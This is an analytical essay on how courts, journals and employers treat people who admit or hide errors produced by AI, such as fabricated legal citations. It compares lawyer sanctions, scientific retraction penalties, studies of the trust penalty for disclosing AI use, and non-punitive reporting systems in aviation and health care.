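Both sides then asked the judges to decide the appeal without a hearing, and the judges refused. While preparing for the hearing, Rounds noticed the two fake cases and told Sethi. They could still have reported the problem before anyone else raised it, but Sethi filed a motion that called the cases "typographical errors" and replaced them with real cases that had similar names. Neither of the real cases supported the argument. At the hearing, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI,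 and a few minutes later conceded that it was possible.

The judges decided the appeal in the family's favour, but fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before the court for six months. The Ninth Circuit wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use in their motion and apologised for not checking. It attributed the severity of the discipline, including the suspension, to their repeated lack of candour. The suspension is therefore the best available estimate of the added penalty for their dishonesty, which increased when the immigration appeals board suspended Sethi as well.

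"May have been warranted" is still a vague offer. A lawyer who finds a fake case will learn from these opinions that lying is dangerous, but not what to expect after telling the truth.

### Does candour after exposure reduce the penalty?

The best attempt at a systematic answer is Feldman's *After the Hallucination* (2026), which reviewed 100 recent, resolved US cases involving lawyers from Charlotin's database. It then narrowed them to those with a meaningful connection to AI, a final outcome and enough detail to judge how the lawyer had responded. Lawyers who promptly admitted the error faced serious consequences much less often, while those who gave misleading explanations, blamed others or made further errors after a warning faced them more often. But nearly every case with a highly material error ended in a serious consequence, so candour seems to have helped least where the error was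 worst.

Belanger (2025), in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, looked at 23 cases in which lawyers were sanctioned. In many, judges advised that the simplest way for lawyers to reduce a penalty was to admit AI use as soon as someone detected it, be humble, and report themselves to the relevant legal associations.

I would still be careful about reading Feldman's result as cause and effect. Lawyers who made an innocent mistake have less to hide, so they may both confess sooner and deserve a lighter penalty. Also, most of what we know about a lawyer's response comes from the judge's opinion, and a judge who has decided to be lenient is more likely to describe an apology as prompt and sincere.

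Penalties in individual cases don't consistently track candor or the size of the error. Vaquill AI lists a court-appointed lawyer, in *United States v. Farris*, whose briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated two real cases. The judges credited his prompt and candid response, but he still lost his pay for the appeal, was removed from the case and faced possible discipline. The lawyer in *In re Nwaubani* cited three non-existent cases and received only a public admonishment. He had denied using AI, and the judges neither accepted nor rejected the denial. On those facts, the candid lawyer received the harsher penalty for the smaller error.

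A Delaware case last month allows a closer comparison, because one judge ruled on three lawyers over the same brief. Law360 reports that the magistrate judge found all three had violated professional rules but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility for the brief's errors even though he said he had received it at the last minute. His candour may have helped him, but so may having had the least time to check the brief.

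Staying silent can also bring a surprisingly light penalty. In *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, the Third Circuit reprimanded Daniel Pallen, who had filed a brief summarising eight decisions by the drug agency. Seven summaries were badly wrong and the eighth decision did not exist. When the government set out the errors in its response, Pallen called them "immaterial misstatements" without checking any of the decisions. About a week later he worked out that AI had produced the summaries, but he did nothing for the next three months, until the judges ordered him to supply copies of the decisions.

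The judges decided not to fine him because they had never ruled on AI errors before and had not warned him about the particular rule he broke. They added that their decision would have been different if he had checked the citations when he received the government's brief and told them what he found.

Their reasoning also let Pallen benefit from not checking. The ethics rule on false statements covers only statements a lawyer *knows* to be false, and two of the judges doubted that he knew, since he had never read the decisions. They punished him for incompetence instead. The third judge objected that a lawyer should not be able to escape the rule by refusing to check, and wanted a harsher penalty. The Ninth Circuit was stricter in *Lnu*, inferring from the circumstances that the lawyers knew their explanation was false. Its approach gives a lawyer who suspects an error a much stronger reason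 to check.

### What it costs to be let off

Some lawyers who admit their errors avoid sanctions, but they often pay in other ways. According to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*, a federal judge in Oregon decided in November 2025 not to impose formal sanctions on the law firm Buchalter, after one of its lawyers took responsibility for fake cases in a filing and the firm promised to educate its staff. Buchalter also donated $5,000 to a local legal aid organisation and offered to reimburse its client and the opposing lawyers for the time the errors had wasted (JDJournal, 2025). The donation alone was more than the median fine. Avoiding a formal finding of misconduct was probably worth the money for a large firm, but a solo lawyer might find a $1,000 fine easier to bear.

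A judge's leniency doesn't bind anyone else. In a case Wolf covered for Fox News, Judge Cullen in Virginia chose not to sanction Guyer, a lawyer who had admitted using AI. The state bar opened an investigation anyway, and Guyer reported himself to the bar in Oregon, where he holds his licence.

Reporting oneself to a regulator doesn't guarantee leniency from the judge. The lawyer in *In re Martin*, the Chicago bankruptcy case that ended in a $5,500 fine, had already reported himself to the Illinois disciplinary commission, given up his claim to be paid for the case and watched an online course. PC Gamer's *Judge sends hangdog lawyer to AI school after he's caught using ChatGPT* quotes the judge as saying that "while I appreciate their candor and efforts", there had to be consequences.

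The word "self-report" is misleading in cases like these, because the lawyers went to a regulator only after their errors had come to light. Letters of apology can mislead in the same way. When Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge, an opposing firm's lawyers had already found the errors, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

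Journalists haven't done obviously better by being candid. Edwards lost his job and Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, though both admitted their errors publicly.

### Lawyers who corrected the record first

True self-reports are much harder to find. In all 114 cases Pfefferkorn studied, an opponent or the court identified the inaccuracies. The closest examples are lawyers who corrected a filing before their opponents complained, and most of them did not explain how the error happened.

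In *Laguna HW v. Wilson*, the appellants' lawyer asked to replace an opening brief at least six weeks before the other side's response was due. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Example of a Lawyer-Filed Brief That Apparently Includes Citations Hallucinated* reproduces the motion, in which the lawyer explained that parts of "a working and research document" had ended up in the brief by mistake. The lawyer removed the citations that apparently did not exist and, to reassure the court, promised not to add new ones, which left some arguments without the support originally cited for them. The lawyer did not mention AI in the motion, but the opponents suggested it had been used.

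A quiet correction like this protects the court from relying on a fake case, which is the most urgent thing, but it doesn't help anyone learn how the fake got there. The Ninth Circuit now requires a lawyer who discovers an AI fabrication to immediately tell both the court and the opposing lawyers, say what kind of error it is, and explain how it came about. Sethi failed to meet that requirement a second time in another appeal, where he listed two fake cases as "errors" and supplied replacements without admitting that the originals had never existed.

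The judges also wrote that there is "no upside" to denying AI use. That is true once a judge has started asking questions, but before then there is an obvious upside, because the fake cases disappear and perhaps nobody asks about them. A cynical reader of *Lnu* might even conclude that Sethi should not have corrected anything. The government had missed the fake cases, and the judges began the hearing by asking about the errors his motion had listed. They may well have found those errors without his help, but another lawyer in his position can't be sure that they would have.

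The closest case to a full self-report is that of Kathryn Curry, a California lawyer defending a software company in Chicago. A brief cited two cases that ChatGPT had invented. Her new local counsel could not find the cases and alerted her, and she says she filed a correction immediately. A magistrate judge doubted her account and recommended a $5,000 sanction and a referral to the court's executive committee. Law360's *Atty Avoids Sanctions After Adding AI Hallucinations To Brief* reports that District Judge Thomas Durkin rejected both recommendations in 2025. He believed Curry's explanation that the text came from a "teaching moment" when she was showing her daughter the dangers of AI.

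Curry was cleared, but only after supplying several more affidavits and other evidence that, according to Law360, the magistrate judge had not seen. If that took ten hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, it cost $3,000, the same as the median fine. She also became a national news story. Her case suggests that *R* can be large even when a court eventually reaches the right decision.

We can't infer what usually happens from one case, and the missing cases could support either answer. A judge who receives a prompt correction and accepts it has no reason to write an opinion. The published record would therefore look much the same whether judges nearly always forgave lawyers who reported themselves or lawyers hardly ever reported themselves. A researcher could find out by searching court dockets for corrected briefs and notices of errata, looking up the citations that lawyers had removed,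 and tracking what happened to the lawyers. The search would also show how many of them explained what caused the error.

### What retractions cost scientists

Researchers know more about what happens to scientists who report their own errors, because they can count those scientists' citations. None of this research is about AI fabrications.

In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) compared citations to the earlier papers of authors who had a retraction with citations to closely matched papers by authors who had none. After a retraction, the earlier papers received an average of 6.9% fewer citations per year than the matched papers. The losses extended to papers published up to a decade before the retracted one, but they did not occur when the authors had reported the error themselves.

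If that result is causal, science is close to the arrangement that works best in the model, with a real penalty for being exposed and almost none for reporting one's own error. But authors who commit fraud rarely turn themselves in, so the self-reported errors were probably more innocent. Other scientists may have been lenient more because of the kind of mistake than because of the confession. A notice that credits the authors with finding an error may also omit that a critic had privately asked them about it.

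Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found a similar overall loss. After a retraction, citations to a scientist's earlier work fell by about 10% compared with those of similar scientists who had no retractions. Eminent scientists lost more than less distinguished ones when the cause was misconduct, but not when it was an honest mistake. The researchers argue that a retraction changes what readers believe about the rest of an author's work. Readers had trusted the eminent scientists more, so evidence of fraud lowered their opinion further.

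On that explanation, an AI fabrication might do lasting damage to someone's reputation even if they report it themselves. A scientist who admits to mislabelling a spreadsheet column gives readers little reason to doubt their other papers, but one who admits to an invented reference has also admitted to citing something they never read. Readers may reasonably wonder how often that happened. An author could reduce the doubt by checking the references in their other recent papers and publishing the result, as Butler Snow did with its old filings.

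Scientists also seem to expect owning up to harm their reputations more than it does. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, gave 281 published scientists scenarios in which other researchers fail to reproduce a finding. The scientists overestimated how much this would harm the original author's reputation, and they thought better of an author who admitted being wrong than of one who did not. The cases were hypothetical, though, and the failure was already known, so the study measured how scientists judge an admission made after exposure.

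For *Doing the Right Thing* (2018), Hosseini, Hilhorst and colleagues interviewed 14 scientists whose papers had been retracted for honest errors that the authors had reported to the journal. All 14 had worried about their reputation and career, but all said afterwards that the retraction had not damaged their reputation, and some thought it had improved it. Scientists whose careers had suffered may have been less willing to be interviewed, so outcomes overall are probably not quite as good.

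Whether people report an error depends on the consequences they expect, which in these studies are worse than the ones they face. Lawyers have even more reason to overestimate the consequences, because they are more likely to hear about sanctions than about corrections a judge quietly accepted. The Ninth Circuit, for example, ordered Sethi and Rounds to send its ruling to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their pending cases.

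Most of the 14 scientists had asked the journal for a correction, but the editors had decided to retract the paper instead.

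## Do professionals hide their use of AI?

Most published work that contains AI-written text does not mention AI. It is unclear how much of this is deliberate, because many writers are not required to disclose AI use and others think a little polishing doesn't need to be disclosed. But writers do have a reason to hide it, because in most experiments people think less of someone who admits to using AI, even when the work is identical.

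### What disclosure costs

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output.

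Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. People who use AI therefore risk losing more trust by staying silent, much like a lawyer with a fake case in an old brief. Silence is safer for them than for the lawyer, though, because it is difficult to prove that a particular person used AI for a draft, while anyone can look up a citation and show that it is fake.

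*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) reported a further experiment and a replication, and both confirmed the trust penalty for disclosing AI use. The researchers attribute the penalty to doubts about whether people who use AI are working in the normal way, are committed to the job and are expressing their own judgement. They had also done the earlier research, so this was not an independent check, but other teams have found similar penalties.

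Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four studies of what workers fear and what observers think. Dolan (2025) describes them in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool. Their fears were realistic, because when 1,215 people rated fictional employees, they judged those with AI help as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who had help from a colleague or no help at all.

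The penalty also depended on who was judging and on the task. In a hiring study, 1,718 people played managers whose pay would depend on the candidate they chose. Managers who didn't use AI tended to favour candidates who didn't either, while managers who were frequent users were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the last study, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI.

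All these participants were evaluating strangers from short descriptions. A judge may react less strongly to a lawyer they have known for 20 years, or more strongly if they have just dealt with three fake citations.

In a study by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, even though the computer code was identical. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Worse work therefore can't explain the lost trust in this task, though it could explain some of it elsewhere. Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with over 4,000 participants in which the label "AI-generated" reduced trust in a news story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports a consistent penalty for disclosing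 AI use in creative writing across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants.

### A result that points the other way

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate research abstracts. A language model had written some abstracts and edited others. About half the readers were told which were which, and the rest had to guess. The table gives their average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

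| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Written by a human | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by a human, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Disclosure seems to have raised trust, most of all for edited abstracts. But the significance tests compare each average with zero, not the two groups of readers with each other, so the difference between the groups may be partly due to chance. Trust in the purely human abstracts also rose, which suggests that readers liked knowing a text's origin more than they liked AI.

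Staying silent about AI use was a disadvantage here because these readers already suspected it. Those who had to guess thought that AI had written or edited 18 of the 32 human-written abstracts they judged. Every participant had used a language model. In the earlier experiments, many people probably assumed that nobody had used AI unless told otherwise. If that explains the difference, the penalty for disclosing AI use should shrink as such use becomes normal, though perhaps not for people who have AI do all the work. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), a November study of AI systems that review papers, found no penalty for disclosing AI assistance, but every system penalised papers whose authors disclosed that AI had done all the work.

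### What surveys can show

*New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, a survey by the workplace software company Atlassian, suggests that few knowledge workers hide their use of AI. It reports that 94% had used AI in the past month and that nearly 80% were entirely open about it with managers and peers. It also found that colleagues were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend AI users for prominent projects, even when the work was identical.

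The 80% figure doesn't cover what these workers tell clients, readers or judges. Someone who hides AI use from a manager may also hide it from a survey. The remaining 20% could include both a person who passes off whole AI-written reports as their own and one who didn't mention using AI to shorten an email. A better survey would ask people about the last piece of work they used AI for, including what the tool did, who needed to know and whether they told those people.

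Researchers' reasons for not disclosing AI use suggest that many don't think they are hiding anything. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, cite a survey of 777 researchers in which possible reasons included believing that the use was appropriate and feeling that using AI had become normal. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) instead emphasises stigma and unclear rules. It adds that researchers trust their own judgement about AI but not their peers', and that those with the least influence have the strongest incentive to stay silent. Clearer rules would help authors who are confused, but would do little for those who expect an editor to judge their work more harshly if they disclose.

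### Undisclosed AI text in newspapers

Audits avoid some of these problems by comparing what writers disclose with what a detector finds. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 online articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, the detector Shah and Levy used on court complaints. Pangram flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-written. When the researchers examined 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, only seven disclosed AI use.

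Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, so the detector's error rate matters. They tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, which almost nobody could have written with ChatGPT, and it flagged five (0.1%). At that rate it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 articles, but it flagged about 17,000. False alarms therefore can't explain the result, unless Pangram does much worse on routine local news than on opinion pieces in national papers.

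A flag still doesn't prove that a writer hid their use of AI. Pangram labelled 43% of the flagged articles as a mixture of human and AI writing, and it can't identify what the AI contributed. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, so most of these writers broke no published rule. A reporter may also not know that an article contains AI text. Pangram classed one *Calexico Chronicle* article as human-written, but the article contained an apparently AI-generated quotation that a source had probably supplied.

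Editors may be least able to know how outside contributors work. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged about 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Most of the opinion writers it flagged were occasional contributors.

### Undisclosed AI text in scholarly papers

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 leading journals. About 70% had an AI policy, and nearly all of those required disclosure. Yet only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosed AI help with writing. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* adds that the disclosure rate did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy.

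The count probably misses some authors who disclosed their use of AI, because He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgements sections. Some journals ask for the disclosure in a cover letter or through the submission system. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. He and Bu estimate that by then, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

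That ratio depends heavily on the detection method, which estimates AI use across groups of papers and can't separate language polishing from generated text. Richard She ran Pangram on full articles from 13 biomedical journals and found almost no AI text before 2025, but at least one flagged passage in 12.4% of 2025 papers. Combining this figure with He and Bu's disclosure rate gives about 29 papers with AI text for every disclosure. The samples differ, but the gap between use and disclosure is very large on either estimate.

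Authors disclose AI use far more often in some journals and conferences than in others. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, examined medical journals that require every author to answer a question about AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi counted disclosure statements at two computer science conferences, EMNLP and ICLR.

| Papers | Where authors disclose | Share disclosing AI use |
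|---|---|---|
| He and Bu's journals, since 2023 | Methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% |
| 13 JAMA Network journals, 2023 to 2025 | Compulsory question at submission | 2.7% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | Main text or checklist | 40% |
| ICLR 2026, submitted papers | Separate section, encouraged | 64% |

The rates at the conferences are much higher, probably in part because computer scientists use AI more and feel less embarrassed about it. The format may also matter, because authors can easily forget to mention AI if they have to find the right place for it, and a separate section reminds them. A compulsory question isn't enough by itself to produce high rates, since JAMA's covers even editing and only 4.2% of authors answered yes in May 2025.

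The best evidence that authors hide AI use despite a rule against doing so comes from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) found AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted to AACR journals in 2024. The same detector flagged only 0.22% of abstracts submitted before ChatGPT. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes *Nature*'s report that less than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required disclosure.

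Even some of these authors may have misunderstood the rule. For meeting abstracts, AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) require a sentence about any AI used "to produce new text or other material". An author who asked a chatbot to improve clumsy English could reasonably think this produced nothing new, but a detector may flag the result.

### Rules that compel disclosure

American judges have issued more than 100 orders about AI, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Some ban AI-generated filings, and others require lawyers to disclose AI use. A lawyer interviewed for the paper called disclosure orders "vague and unenforceable", because people can't agree whether a spelling correction counts as generative AI.

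A court can avoid that problem by asking all lawyers to certify that they have checked every citation, whether or not they used AI. Signing the statement wouldn't single anyone out. But lawyers already make much the same promise under Rule 11 when they sign a filing. The Fifth Circuit proposed a certification rule for briefs in 2023 and decided against it the next year. It reminded lawyers that existing rules already required them to check their filings, and that using AI would not excuse an error. A certificate might still prompt a hurried lawyer to check, but one who signs briefs without reading them could do the same with the certificate.

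A researcher could measure compliance with disclosure orders by running an AI-text detector on filings in courts that have such orders, then counting how many flagged filings include the required statement.

Publishers' rules are often just as vague. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a disclosure policy, but none of the four major societies behind many of these conferences specified what details to give. Authors have responded with boilerplate. One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions by different authors. In it, the authors took full responsibility for the text, and Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated.

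*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that no mandate will produce truthful disclosure as long as readers rate papers lower for complying. The problem is worst under a ban, because admitting AI use means admitting to breaking the rule. AACR's journals banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023. The number of reviews flagged for AI use fell from 46 to 34 in one quarter, then started rising again, reaching 4.8% of reviews in 2024. Editors can't rely on reviewers to disclose which reviews those are.

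Newspapers' AI policies differ in the same way. Of the 200 newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked, 12 allowed AI, and one such policy required journalists to disclose its use and verify the output. Two newspapers prohibited it. Editors at one of these, the student-run *Michigan Daily*, can dismiss anyone who uses AI to produce content, which gives a writer who has used it a strong reason to hide it.

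### Does hidden use make errors harder to find?

The argument is that people who check work look for the mistakes they expect. An editor who thinks a reporter typed out an interview will look for misspelled names and unclear sentences. If the editor knows a chatbot summarised the interview, the obvious first step is to compare each quotation with the recording.

Russell and colleagues reviewed 100 articles that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human-written, and found invented claims in 41 and 5 respectively. Suppose an editor receives 100 articles, five of them fully AI-written, and has time to check only five. At those rates, an editor with accurate labels could check the AI-written articles and find about two with invented claims. Choosing five at random would find about one such article in every three batches of 100. But the 95 human-written articles would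 contain nearly five with invented claims, so an editor who relied entirely on labels would miss most of the faulty articles. A false statement that nobody used AI would be worse than no statement, because it would make the editor less likely to check the riskiest articles.

There is much less evidence that this happens in practice. Akpinar and colleagues' results support one step, that reviewers can't count on noticing AI use that an author hasn't disclosed. Readers who had to guess recognized only three of 33 fully AI-written abstracts. The lawyers who signed Reeves's motions in *Johnson v. Dunn* didn't know he had used ChatGPT, but they might not have checked his citations even if they had known.

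The closest experiment is *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), in which 40 people read news stories with no AI label, a one-line label or a detailed one. Both labels led readers to check sources more often, but only the detailed label reduced trust. This result is encouraging for short labels, but the participants were ordinary readers, and checking more sources may not mean finding more errors. A direct test would give editors or law clerks the same faulty documents, tell half of them that AI had helped, and count the errors each group caught.

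A label disclosing AI use also becomes less useful as more work carries it. When 64% of papers disclose AI use, and almost all of those disclosures mention editing, a reviewer learns little about where to look for errors. Disclosures would help more if they said which task the AI did and how the author checked the result. For example, if the *PNAS* commentary with invented references had included a note that Copilot formatted its reference list, a copy editor would have known to look up every entry.

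Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how much 21 uses of AI need to be disclosed. They gave some of the lowest ratings to formatting references and finding relevant literature, and the highest to generating artificial data, followed by developing theories and proposing hypotheses. These ratings make sense if disclosure is meant to show who deserves credit for the ideas. Reference formatting should rank near the top if the aim is to catch fabrications, but Mohapatra and Pruthi's proposed policy would make disclosing it optional.

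## How do aviation and medicine protect people who report errors?

A lawyer who finds a fake citation in their own brief has to report it to the judge who can punish them, but American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does have that power, but it generally won't fine or suspend pilots for an honest mistake they report. European aviation and American health care rely more on limiting who can use a report against the people in it.

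### One pilot's report

In September 2011, Richard Boeta flew a small jet from Texas to Florida through airspace where controllers keep planes 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, and where only authorised operators may fly. According to the appeals judge Wiener (2016) in *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, the company that held the authorisation for Boeta's jet had given up that authorisation four months earlier without telling him. When the jet landed, FAA inspectors asked for the paperwork, and Boeta handed them an outdated copy. Within ten days he filed a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

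The FAA started the Aviation Safety Reporting Program in April 1975 and arranged that August for NASA to receive the reports. The FAA expected people to tell it more if it never learned their names (*Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021). Anyone, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics, can file a report on paper or online.

NASA's staff first check each report for crimes and accidents. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with the names still attached, and notify the FAA in both cases. For any other report, an analyst may phone the reporter to ask for more detail. The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date, sends it back to the reporter and keeps no copy.

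Analysts then delete names and remove or generalise dates and times, according to *UAS Safety*, NASA's guidance for drone operators. They often replace the airport's name with "Airport ZZZ". If a hazard is urgent, NASA removes the identifying details and then alerts the FAA. The analysts include retired controllers and mechanics, as well as active and retired pilots, but NASA doesn't let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

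NASA's aviation system uses *confidential reporting*, in which the recipient knows who reported but keeps the identity from employers, regulators and the public. After NASA returns the strip that proves a pilot filed a report, the pilot can decide whether to show it to anyone. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

### What the FAA promises

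The FAA makes two separate promises. It won't use a report to NASA in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. And if it learns of the violation some other way, as it did with Boeta, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will waive the fine or suspension on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
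- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The words "should have" prevent a pilot from extending the deadline by refusing to look into a suspicion. Pallen, the lawyer who benefited from not checking his summaries of drug agency decisions, could not have used that as an excuse under this rule.

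The waiver covers only the penalty. A finding of violation still counts against the pilot and rules out another waiver for five years. Each crew member must also file separately. AINonline's *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2007) describes pilots who wrote that they were also reporting for the first officer, which left the first officer without immunity. NASA also prefers separate reports because several accounts of one incident give its analysts a fuller picture.

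These rules give pilots much more reason to report than lawyers have. A lawyer who reports a fake citation to a court makes exposure certain, while a pilot's report doesn't make exposure more likely and reduces the loss if the FAA finds out anyway. If filing costs *r* and the waiver would save the pilot *W*, filing is worthwhile whenever *r* < *p* × *W*, where *p* is the chance that the FAA finds out from another source. Suppose the form takes $50 worth of time and a 60-day suspension would cost $20,000 in pay. Filing is then worthwhile if the chance of exposure is above 0.25%, compared with 20% for the lawyer in the earlier example.

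The comparison depends on the pilot trusting both promises. The first is easy to keep because NASA never gives the FAA the pilot's name. The second depends on what "inadvertent" means.

### Was the mistake inadvertent?

The FAA suspended Boeta for 60 days despite his report. An administrative judge and then the NTSB upheld the suspension, reasoning that he had chosen not to check whether the authorisation was current.

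The distinction between reckless and inadvertent conduct comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Ferguson v. National Transp. Safety Bd* (1982). In 1979 Lowell Ferguson was captain of a Boeing 737 that landed in the wrong Wyoming town. He had flown more than 12,000 hours, had a clean record, and thought he was in Sheridan. But he hadn't used the radio aids that would have identified the airport, and he hadn't asked why the runway lacked the lights he should have seen. The judges upheld his suspension, holding that reckless conduct can't count as inadvertent even when the pilot didn't mean to do what he did.

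They illustrated the difference with a cup of coffee. Someone who turns suddenly and knocks over the cup has acted inadvertently, but someone who balances it on the edge of a table has not, even if they never wanted it to spill. Likewise, the waiver covers a pilot who misreads an instrument but not one who decides not to look at it.

On that reasoning, Boeta's violation seems not to have been inadvertent. Two of the three appeals judges disagreed. Judge Wiener wrote for the majority that no rule required Boeta to recheck the authorisation before each flight, and that the company had a duty to tell him about the change. The third judge, Stephen Higginson, thought Boeta had good reason to doubt the old paperwork because he knew the company named on it had not dispatched the flight. The majority cancelled the suspension but let the violation stand.

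Boeta got his waiver almost five years after the flight. Wiener worried that pilots would report less if the FAA didn't give them the protection it had promised, and a five-year dispute over one word could discourage them too. But the system also has to exclude people who break rules on purpose. In a ruling published by Justia, a legal website, a pilot named Booher had filed a report but did not contest that one of his violations was deliberate. The FAA kept its promise not to use the report against him, but he lost his licence for a time because deliberate violations don't qualify for a waiver.

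### Who can use a report as evidence?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires captains, controllers, maintenance engineers and ground handlers to report specified risks within 72 hours of learning of them. Anything else can be reported through a separate voluntary system. The report usually goes to the reporter's own employer, which must assign someone to handle it independently and pass the details to a national authority or the EU's aviation agency within another 72 hours. Neither the authority nor the agency may record personal details in its database.

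Reporting to an employer would be risky for staff without strong protection, so the regulation forbids employers from treating people worse because of information in a report, whether they wrote the report or are mentioned in it. An employee can complain to a national body if this happens. The protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. This threshold is high enough that a mechanic who knowingly takes a small shortcut could still be protected, even though they might not qualify for the American waiver.

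Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals and their staff can send reports and analyses to a *patient safety organisation*, an independent body that the government lists for this purpose. The act makes that material privileged, so a patient's lawyer can't demand it or use it in a lawsuit, and a licensing board can't use it to discipline a doctor. A criminal court can use it only after a judge has examined it privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

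| | US aviation (ASRS) | EU aviation | US health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | NASA | Usually the employer, then an aviation authority | A patient safety organisation, directly or through the hospital |
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes, for specified risks | No |
| Can a licensing body use it to discipline the reporter? | No, unless it concerns a crime or accident | No, except for serious misconduct | No |
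| Can someone use it in a civil lawsuit? | The FAA's promise doesn't cover this, but NASA removes the names | National law decides | No |
| Can a prosecutor use it? | Yes, for crimes | National law decides | Only after a judge's private review |
| Does the reporter escape a penalty for the error? | Yes, from the FAA, on the four conditions | Authorities don't prosecute honest violations they learn of only from reports, subject to national criminal law | No |

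The last row shows how much the three systems differ. The FAA waives Boeta's penalty even though its own inspectors caught him. Under the European rule, authorities who catch a pilot themselves can bring proceedings, but they can't use the pilot's report as evidence in disciplinary or administrative cases.

The American health care law doesn't waive any penalty for a reported error. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose. She records it in the patient's chart and writes a separate report explaining that two drugs had nearly identical labels. The patient can't see the report but can sue using the chart, because the law doesn't protect original records. The hospital can't fire the nurse for reporting in good faith, and she can sue for her job and back pay if it does. But the law doesn't clearly stop the hospital from punishing her for the overdose itself, which it can learn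 about from the chart.

This arrangement protects the nurse less than the FAA's waiver would, but it takes nothing away from the patient. The hospital still gets a candid explanation it can use to change the labels.

Regulators are still adding protections of this kind. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October order that generally exempts safety information from public records requests when companies share it through a partnership between government and the aviation industry. The order does not cover reckless conduct or intentional falsification, and the FAA can still publish the findings without identifying anyone.

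### Separating honest error from culpable conduct

All three systems need a way to identify people who don't deserve protection. One is the *substitution test*, which Reason set out in a 1997 book and credited to the psychologist Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine replacing the person with someone of similar training and experience who faces the same circumstances and knows only what the person knew at the time. If the substitute would probably have made the same mistake, punishing the individual is unlikely to help, because the next person in the job will make it too. Reason suggested putting the question to the person's peers.

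Investigators apply the test after more basic questions, such as whether the person intended harm and whether they knowingly broke a clear and workable rule. Its main weakness is that it measures what people normally do. If everyone in an office skips the same check, everyone passes, however dangerous the habit is. When someone passes, investigators should therefore look at the office.

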